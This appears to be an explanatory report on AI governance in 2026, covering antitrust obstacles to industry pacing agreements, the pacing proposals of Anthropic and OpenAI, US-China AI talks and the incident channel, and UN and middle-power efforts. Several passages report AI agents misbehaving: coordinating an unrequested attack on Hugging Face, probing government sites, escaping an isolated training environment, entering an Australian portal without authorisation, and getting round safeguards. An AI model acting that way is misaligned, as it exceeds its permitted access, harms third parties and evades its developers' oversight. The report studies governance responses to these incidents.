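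An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn some deals between competitors, such as fixing prices or cutting output, without considering any justification, and weigh the harms and benefits of other deals. Companies that agreed to delay better models would deprive customers of competition on quality, and lawyers can't be sure which approach a court would take. Those who break the law risk prison, and anyone they harm can sue for three times the damage.

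AI companies that coordinate for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a profession could not overrule it. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. AI companies would be delaying a dangerous technology, whereas the carmakers were accused of delaying a protective one, but the case shows that prosecutors may treat a joint delay in technology as a conspiracy.

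In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a slow pace because each knows that the others would speed up if it cheated. Cartels keep prices high in much the same way, so changing the wording of the law would not by itself make the two easy to tell apart. A regulator would have to decide whether the members of a pacing agreement feared AI or competition, and they could well fear both.

Antitrust law still allows a company to slow down alone, share safety research or join its rivals in lobbying for a law that slows them all. The Justice Department can say in advance that it does not intend to challenge an agreement, but private parties could still sue. Congress could grant an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the companies' request for one "a ruse". An exemption limited to named safety measures and supervised by the government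 would be harder to abuse than a general one. Companies that sell in Europe would also have to comply with European competition law.

### The alarm of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to target it. The damage was small, but the agents had organised themselves against their developer's wishes outside a laboratory. Most earlier evidence of such behaviour came from staged experiments.

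The same month, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them have signed. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

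Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and a senior executive at Google DeepMind. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The employees asked for the ability to slow down rather than a slowdown itself, so people who thought the current pace was fine could also sign, and signing required nothing of their companies. But the employees were the ones who would have to carry out a slowdown, and they identified what was missing more precisely than the signatories of the 2023 pause letter had.

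### Amodei's three steps

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by early September Altman was talking to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei had changed his mind for two reasons. AI progress had been speeding up since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had suffered similar but less severe incidents, and he thought every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

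Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, since the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models, by contrast, offered an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps, which could happen in any order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trained its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
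- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators matter most to the other two steps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing may collapse if firms can hide their newest AI models for long. An evaluator inside the company could see those models early. But to deter cheating, evaluators would have to tell rivals or a regulator what they found. If they reported only to the company, it would be safer, but its competitors would have no more reason to trust it.

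Elon Musk answered that "Dario is right", according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Altman supported pacing the following day. He accepted that it would have a downside but thought maintaining confidence in American companies justified it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that this was the company's second halt in three months. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites. It later said it had paused because an agent had escaped from an isolated training environment. On either account,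 OpenAI was responding to its own failures, and it did not wait for its rivals to stop too.

### Who should set the pace

The political scientist Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry answer that question for itself. He believed Amodei was sincere but noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his view, Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also argued that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

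Karpf had a more specific objection to embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors paid them as much as its engineers earned, they would not be independent. If they earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He thought the most likely result was something like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

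This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary evaluators, but a weaker one against having them. An evaluator without legal power can still notice a broken promise and make it public, which nobody outside the company could do before. Amodei had also called on governments to require other companies to accept evaluators. In November, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. He proposed a law that would make them compulsory, require risk assessments and independent tests, and let the government block dangerous training or releases.

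Amodei's broader answer is the "race to the top", in which a company that behaves responsibly puts pressure on the others. He gave an example from recruitment. When candidates chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few did, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

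Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this was a bad trade because Anthropic races to build superintelligence in order to set an example, and its rivals copy both the example and the race. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as he believes they are, the others gain little by matching them. The method is also limited because a rival can copy a safety practice to attract engineers, but has much less reason to copy a delay that loses it customers.

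### Six weeks

Amodei announced such a delay in the same essay, on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data.) The company would use the time mainly to improve alignment and better protect its model weights. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

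*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wanted the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement or understanding.

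Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, welcomed the announcement but doubted that the postponement would achieve much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the following median estimates from the group's model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
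| 14-day wait, for as long as AI keeps accelerating its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving algorithms and later stages of training, with help from existing models, and use what they learn when pretraining starts. A waiting period causes a longer delay because it keeps the newest model out of the research that leads to the next one.

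These figures are uncertain. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the postponement, and the estimate for the longer wait is based on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement. The figures also don't measure everything the delay could achieve. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal in six weeks, that helps even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be substantial for Anthropic's business but barely slow the technology.

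### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on a limit to how much more capable than people superintelligence may become, but announced no new delay. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

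OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is especially practical because developers can estimate it fairly well from the size of a training run before they begin, which they cannot do for most dangerous abilities.

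Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a limit. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in how well they act on their own, depending on their training and tools. Scores also depend on the text that testers choose, which a model may have seen in training. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure.

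Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman has also told his employees about three industry proposals for pacing, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find it hard to get every developer to agree. OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind. It had promised in 2018 to give way to a careful rival, whereas the limit it was now proposing would also bind that rival.

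### Whether one country can slow down alone

Even if every American company agreed to slow down, Chinese companies could continue. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese companies continued at their present pace, American companies could therefore delay a dangerous capability by no more than 6 to 12 months before China reached it first, less than the "year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September. Tighter export controls might lengthen the lead, and Chinese progress could slow if it depends on copying American models.

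Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. He would have American companies pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that they are serious, while the government tried to negotiate a deal such as *AI 2040: Plan A*. The companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

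Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His point about authoritarian states applies to a pause by democracies alone, but not to one that China also observed and both sides could verify. His deeper disagreement with Lifland is about safety, since Lifland does not expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligence reliably within a year or two.

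Lifland's plan, unlike Amodei's, also risks China agreeing to negotiate and using the time to catch up. If American companies stopped for three months while Chinese companies continued, the American companies could lose a quarter to half of their lead before either side signed anything.

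## The United States and China in 2026

American companies could slow down for longer if Chinese companies slowed down too, but the two governments would probably have to arrange that. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. According to the US treasury secretary, they also agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. None of this limits what either country may build, and in the autumn both governments moved to tighten export controls on AI technology.

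### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for a general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. If the trend held, other developers' models would reach the same level by about November.

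The two governments had different reasons to worry. The United States faced the risk that a Chinese equivalent of Mythos could soon be available to any criminal, including those who attack American companies, because Chinese companies often publish the weights of their best models. China's concern was Mythos itself, which an American company already had and did not sell to Chinese organisations that wanted to protect themselves. Both countries also run much of the same software.

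The dates fit MacCarthy and Schonander's view that Mythos restarted the talks. Fudan CGAIG, an AI governance centre in Shanghai, says *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 6 May that the two governments were weighing an official AI dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump arrived in Beijing a week later. Mythos can help explain why he and Xi discussed AI, but it doesn't explain the meeting itself, because Trump had accepted Xi's invitation the previous November.

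On 19 May, China announced that it and the United States had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had constructive exchanges on the subject. He called the countries the "two leading AI powers" and said they should promote AI's development and improve its governance, but he did not mention any particular danger.

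The talks then took four months to begin. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first on AI under Trump. (The Biden administration had held one round in Geneva in 2024.)

### Two texts from Washington

Trade negotiators did much of the preparation. Bessent met Chinese officials in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit, and the two teams discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. China described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" (Xinhua, *Chinese,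 US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

Using the trade negotiators for talks on AI safety helped because they already knew each other and met regularly. But they were also bargaining over tariffs, so either side could be tempted to make concessions on one issue in exchange for gains on the other.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Both presidents mentioned AI in their opening remarks, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Jeff Bezos and Google's Sundar Pichai were on the guest list for the state dinner, according to Wang (2026), in *Trump and Xi Meet Ahead of State Dinner With Top A.I. Leaders*. Late on the last evening, the US government published its account of the results, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government's list followed on 26 September, in Xinhua's *China and the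 United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI are nearly identical:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
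| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts match closely, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments seem to have counted the New York talks as the first.

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term the Chinese text does not use. The White House uses it to mean AI in general, so the difference between the texts hardly matters for now. It would matter in an agreement with obligations, because a limit on "super intelligence" would cover ordinary chatbots in the White House's sense of the term but no existing system in the technical sense.

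According to China's list, the two countries' armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw such steps as an effort to make the calmer relationship less dependent on the two presidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The AI passages, however, don't define an incident, require either government to report one or name the officials in charge. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also quickly set a limit on the talks. Stan quotes him as saying that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control".

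It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. The presidents discussed AI in person two days later, but their conversation was a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists.

### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi next met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Trump used his speech there to reject outside control of AI. Reports differ on how he described the regulation he opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, which could include strict American laws. Anadolu's Turkish-language *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*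 (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation and said the United States would not allow it. The second version is closer to what Kratsios had written in September.

Trump was less dismissive of the dangers than he had been two months earlier. According to Anadolu, he called AI the biggest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and almost entirely good. He said it also had some bad elements that people had to manage very carefully, but did not specify them.

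Xi told Trump that the two countries should increase contacts and coordination, prevent AI's risks and ensure that the technology always remained under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The plan would be a natural place for commitments on AI.

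The most specific result came from Bessent, who described it on American television the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives two versions of it:

- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version would forbid most autonomous weapons, while the second would allow nearly all of them. For example, a drone that picks out and attacks one truck has made a military decision, but few officers would call the attack a major operation. American policy fits the second version, since the United States opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at that month's UN conference.

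"Involved" is also vague. It covers both an officer who studies each target for ten minutes and one who approves a list of 500 targets in ten minutes. Neither country could tell from outside which of these the other was doing.

Even the narrower version covers more than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which was only about nuclear weapons, and it could offer the same kind of reassurance. However, Bessent mentioned no signed text, and Xi's call for human control is much more general. Until the Chinese government gives its own description, it is safer to treat the understanding as an American account of a conversation.

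BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and the phrase may refer to the military understanding, which Bessent said included other safeguards. The article also reports that Trump said he and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump habitually calls all AI "superintelligence", so they may not have been discussing systems far more capable than people.

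### Chips and export licences

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Earlier controls had focused mainly on chip shipments to China, but companies can also train models on chips they rent in other countries.

Bessent said the best chip Chinese companies could buy under the policy, with a licence, was still Nvidia's H200, which he described as second-tier. He said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

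The Chinese government had published a draft of its own controls on 16 October. The draft lists 23 technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a news report from that month. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. In the draft, the government exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

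China's commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The draft could help with that, because a government that licenses model exports can refuse to license a dangerous model. The draft could also give China something to bargain with. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that many industries need. ABC News reports that a year later the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments.

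If export controls keep American companies further ahead, those companies can spend longer on safety before China catches up. But the controls also make China less likely to believe that an American offer to slow down together is sincere. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators were already arguing before the Washington summit that the United States wanted AI talks only because it feared losing the race. They also expected further restrictions, which came within two months.

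Export controls may also make a future agreement harder to verify, because inspectors would find Chinese-made chips harder to trace than Nvidia's. If Bessent is right about why H200 orders are so low, American policy is helping to move Chinese AI onto the chips that are hardest for outsiders to count.

### Whether they fear the same thing

In September each government at first treated the warnings about AI as a trick by the other. Trump called the idea that AI threatened humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, ChinaTechNews reports. Chinese leaders and state media accused Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. This suspicion keeps each side from believing that the other's fear is real.

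Both governments softened their language within weeks but still emphasised different dangers. In Washington, Xi proposed that the two countries guard together against the misuse of AI, and in Shenzhen he spoke of keeping it under human control. Bessent said people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and called the American lead the best defence against them. Like JD Vance in Paris, he described a danger from a rival rather than from the technology itself.

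The best evidence of serious Chinese concern about loss of control is *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

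*Qiushi* is more informative than a speech to foreigners because its main readers are Party officials, and its editors are unlikely to publish a view that the leadership rejects. But the Party knows that foreigners also read the journal, and a country that is behind has a motive to sound worried. An action that required a sacrifice, such as delaying a Chinese model for safety reasons, would be much stronger evidence than an essay. The October export rules don't qualify, because they limit what leaves China and not what Chinese companies build.

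Trump's statements are equally hard to interpret, because he dismissed the danger in the same month that his administration proposed the alert system. The administration may be worried about AI-driven attacks without accepting that AI could escape control.

Specialists from the two countries agree on more than their leaders do. American and Chinese experts who met in October 2025 concluded in a consensus document that AI posed "systemic risks that no single country can address alone" (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026). They also noted that both countries saw AI as a core source of future competitiveness, so recognising the shared danger had not made either country less intent on winning.

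Publications from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, identify more specific shared dangers. One contributor warns that, because the great powers trust each other so little, either could mistake an AI-driven cyber incident for deliberate escalation. The contributor adds that AI may give small groups biological abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, which would benefit neither country. Another Tsinghua CISS text, on nuclear command systems, calls a complete ban on AI in them unrealistic. It recommends agreeing on red lines, with help from scholars and retired officers who can keep talking when officials can't.

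People who attend such meetings are more interested in cooperation than most, so their agreement is weak evidence about their governments' positions. Still, it shows where official talks could start. Both sides raise cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear command, and a government can worry about AI's role in each without believing that AI might turn against its makers.

### What to negotiate first

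MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue limited to experts exchanging technical practices for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI. The governments would not negotiate an agreement or discuss export controls, open-source policy or Chinese access to American models. Each delegation would include both senior officials and technical experts, to avoid a repeat of the 2024 talks in Geneva.

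This plan is the most likely to continue if relations between the two countries temporarily worsen, since neither has to concede anything. But it leaves out some of the most important subjects. Experts would have to discuss misuse without mentioning open-source policy, even though open-source models are one of the main routes to misuse. China might also lose interest in talks that exclude the chip controls it most wants to change. Keeping the subjects separate will be especially difficult if Bessent remains in charge, since he has been handling AI, trade and chips together.

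The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, would put loss of control first. In principle, this is the easiest danger to cooperate on. A country might keep a cyberweapon secret because it hopes to use it, but it has no such reason to hide a method that stops its own AI from escaping. Cooperation would be politically difficult because Trump would have to send officials to discuss a fear that he called a conspiracy in September. The two sides would also need to be careful about what they shared, because research on controlling AI can reveal how a company trains its models.

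The Asia Society, an American organisation that promotes ties with Asia, proposes that each country first build an agency that matches the other's. China has no single counterpart to the American testing centre. If an American tester found that a model could evade its safeguards, it would be unclear whom to tell in Beijing or whether that person could order a Chinese company to act.

Agencies are slow to build, however, and if new models become as capable as Mythos within about seven months, an agency that takes two years to establish will face a very different problem when it starts work. The proposals can also be combined. Technical experts could begin by comparing tests for cyberattacks and use the same meetings to work out which offices should deal with each other permanently. The two sides could raise loss of control by discussing past incidents, which are harder to dismiss as a conspiracy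 than predictions are.

### How an incident channel would work

The channel is the most practical of the September agreements, but also the least finished. Bessent has said its purpose is to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two governments would tell each other. EconoTimes adds that public statements don't identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

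In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews. If a similar agent, working on a harmless task for an American customer, broke into a Chinese ministry's network, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and wouldn't know whether a person had ordered it.

A channel between governments can carry only what they know, so the company must first notice the problem and tell its own government. A company that fears lawsuits or embarrassment may spend days investigating in private, so each country would need a rule requiring companies to report quickly. The rule would have to allow incomplete reports, because what the agent has done may still be unknown in the first hours.

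An official then has to decide whether the incident qualifies. If the threshold is "a threat to national security", the official may hesitate, because applying it takes judgement and using the channel would mean admitting to something serious. If every intrusion qualifies, important alerts will be lost among those about ordinary crime. A factual test would be easier to apply. For example, the governments could agree to send a warning whenever an AI system has entered computers in the other country without being told to and its developer has not stopped it within an hour.

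For a message between the United States and China to reach someone who can act on it, each country would need a named office, open day and night, with translators and technical staff who can contact network operators and military commanders. Each office would need a way to prove that its messages are genuine, since AI can imitate an official's voice or writing. The two offices would also need an agreed vocabulary, as their governments currently use different names for the technology.

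A useful warning would state when the incident began, which systems the agent had reached, whether it was still running and how to block it. The company would not have to hand over the model or disclose its training methods. Investigators could add the cause later.

### Whether anyone would believe a warning

The Chinese officials still have to decide whether the warning is true, because a government that had ordered the attack might also call it an accident. Suppose they begin by thinking an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They expect the Americans to send a warning after 90 percent of real accidents, and to send a false one as cover for 60 percent of deliberate attacks. When a warning arrives, the probability that the incident is an accident is

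(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The warning raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 60 percent. The most convincing warning is one that would ruin a real attack, because an attacker would be much less willing to send it. If the warning includes instructions that really do shut the agent out, an attacker might send it in only 10 percent of cases, and the probability of an accident would rise to 90 percent.

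The channel could also make matters worse. Under the first set of assumptions, if no warning arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident falls to 20 percent. Silence is evidence of an attack only if a channel exists, so with one in place, a slow company or a confused duty officer could make an accident look like an attack to Chinese officials. It would be dangerous to announce a channel long before it worked, or to leave the two sides with different ideas of what they must report.

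Each government also needs a reason to be honest. A government that sends a warning admits that one of its companies has lost control of a system, and the other could respond with sanctions, publicity or an attack on the weakness the warning revealed. The two governments could promise not to punish a prompt report and to use its details only for defence. This promise would be hard to enforce, but a government that broke it would probably receive no more warnings. They could also review past incidents at regular meetings, as American and Soviet naval officers did after 1972.

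Finally, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. The two countries' record with military lines supports this. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. Monthly tests and joint exercises would let both offices find broken equipment and unclear instructions early. They would not stop a leader from refusing a call in protest, so the governments would do well to agree in advance that technical warnings will continue even when they suspend other talks.

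## The United Nations, the G20 and the middle powers in 2026

Trump and Xi included no other country in their dialogue or incident channel, although other countries already face some of the same dangers. Late in 2026, hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state benefits. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the hackers had used AI tools (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

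A government without a leading laboratory still has some influence. It can help build agreement about the science, set conditions on the models that companies sell in its market, withhold parts of the chip supply chain, test models or mediate between the two leading countries. In 2026 these governments worked mostly on scientific agreement, testing and mediation.

### A scientific panel for every country

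The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, by a resolution adopted without a vote. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel's remit excludes military uses, and its members review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and report once a year, without telling governments which policies to adopt.

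The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual two-day meeting where governments and others discuss the panel's findings. The Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The two co-chairs write a non-binding summary of each session. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so none of them can block it.

The United States had turned against the panel by February 2026, when the Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China voted in favour. The panel still includes two American and two Chinese experts, because members don't represent their governments.

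Every UN member could vote on who joined the panel, which gives small countries a say they lack in Bengio's report. That may make the panel's findings harder to dismiss as the opinion of rich countries. But like the climate panel, it reviews published research, so it would learn of a worrying result inside a company only after somebody made it public.

The Global Dialogue did not give governments a body that could act on such a result. In September, two months after the Dialogue was due to meet in Geneva, a group of national leaders was still asking UN members to "explore creating" one.

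### The red lines deadline

In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with strong means of enforcement.

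The organisers left governments to choose the limits but offered examples, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without permission. A government can keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons by deciding to, although outsiders can't easily check that it has. But a model might copy itself against its developer's wishes, so a ban on self-copying would need tests that reveal the ability in advance and rules on what to do with a model that fails them.

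By early December 2026 governments had agreed on no enforceable red lines. The closest result was the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, but it had no means of enforcement. The signatories' 15-month deadline was always ambitious. It required governments worldwide to agree on much more than the one sentence about nuclear weapons that had taken Biden and Xi over a year.

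### China's organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race. Li wanted it to help countries develop AI together, share the benefits more evenly and align their rules and standards more closely. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China suggested Shanghai as the seat, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit that November.

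Representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany, attended a meeting in Shanghai where a Chinese official explained the plan, but attending did not make their countries members.

Critics suspect that China wants to win customers for its models, shape technical standards to suit its companies and gather support against American export controls. These motives are plausible, but the offer can still be useful to a country that can't afford American models or fears losing access to them.

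The proposal's more serious gap as a response to shared danger is that Li did not suggest letting anyone inspect Chinese laboratories, so the organisation could not reassure Washington that China was restraining its AI development. It would mainly spread AI and common rules for using it. That could still help with verification later, if developing countries gained the expertise to test models themselves.

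### Two calls from the middle powers

"Middle powers" is a loose term for countries that have some wealth or influence but cannot compel either of the two countries leading in AI. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had just tested Claude Mythos, and Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work.

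Leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, went further on 21 September. They included the leaders of Norway, Finland, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. Their appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), followed recent cases in which AI systems had got round safeguards and entered real computer systems. It contains three requests:

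- Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment, by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
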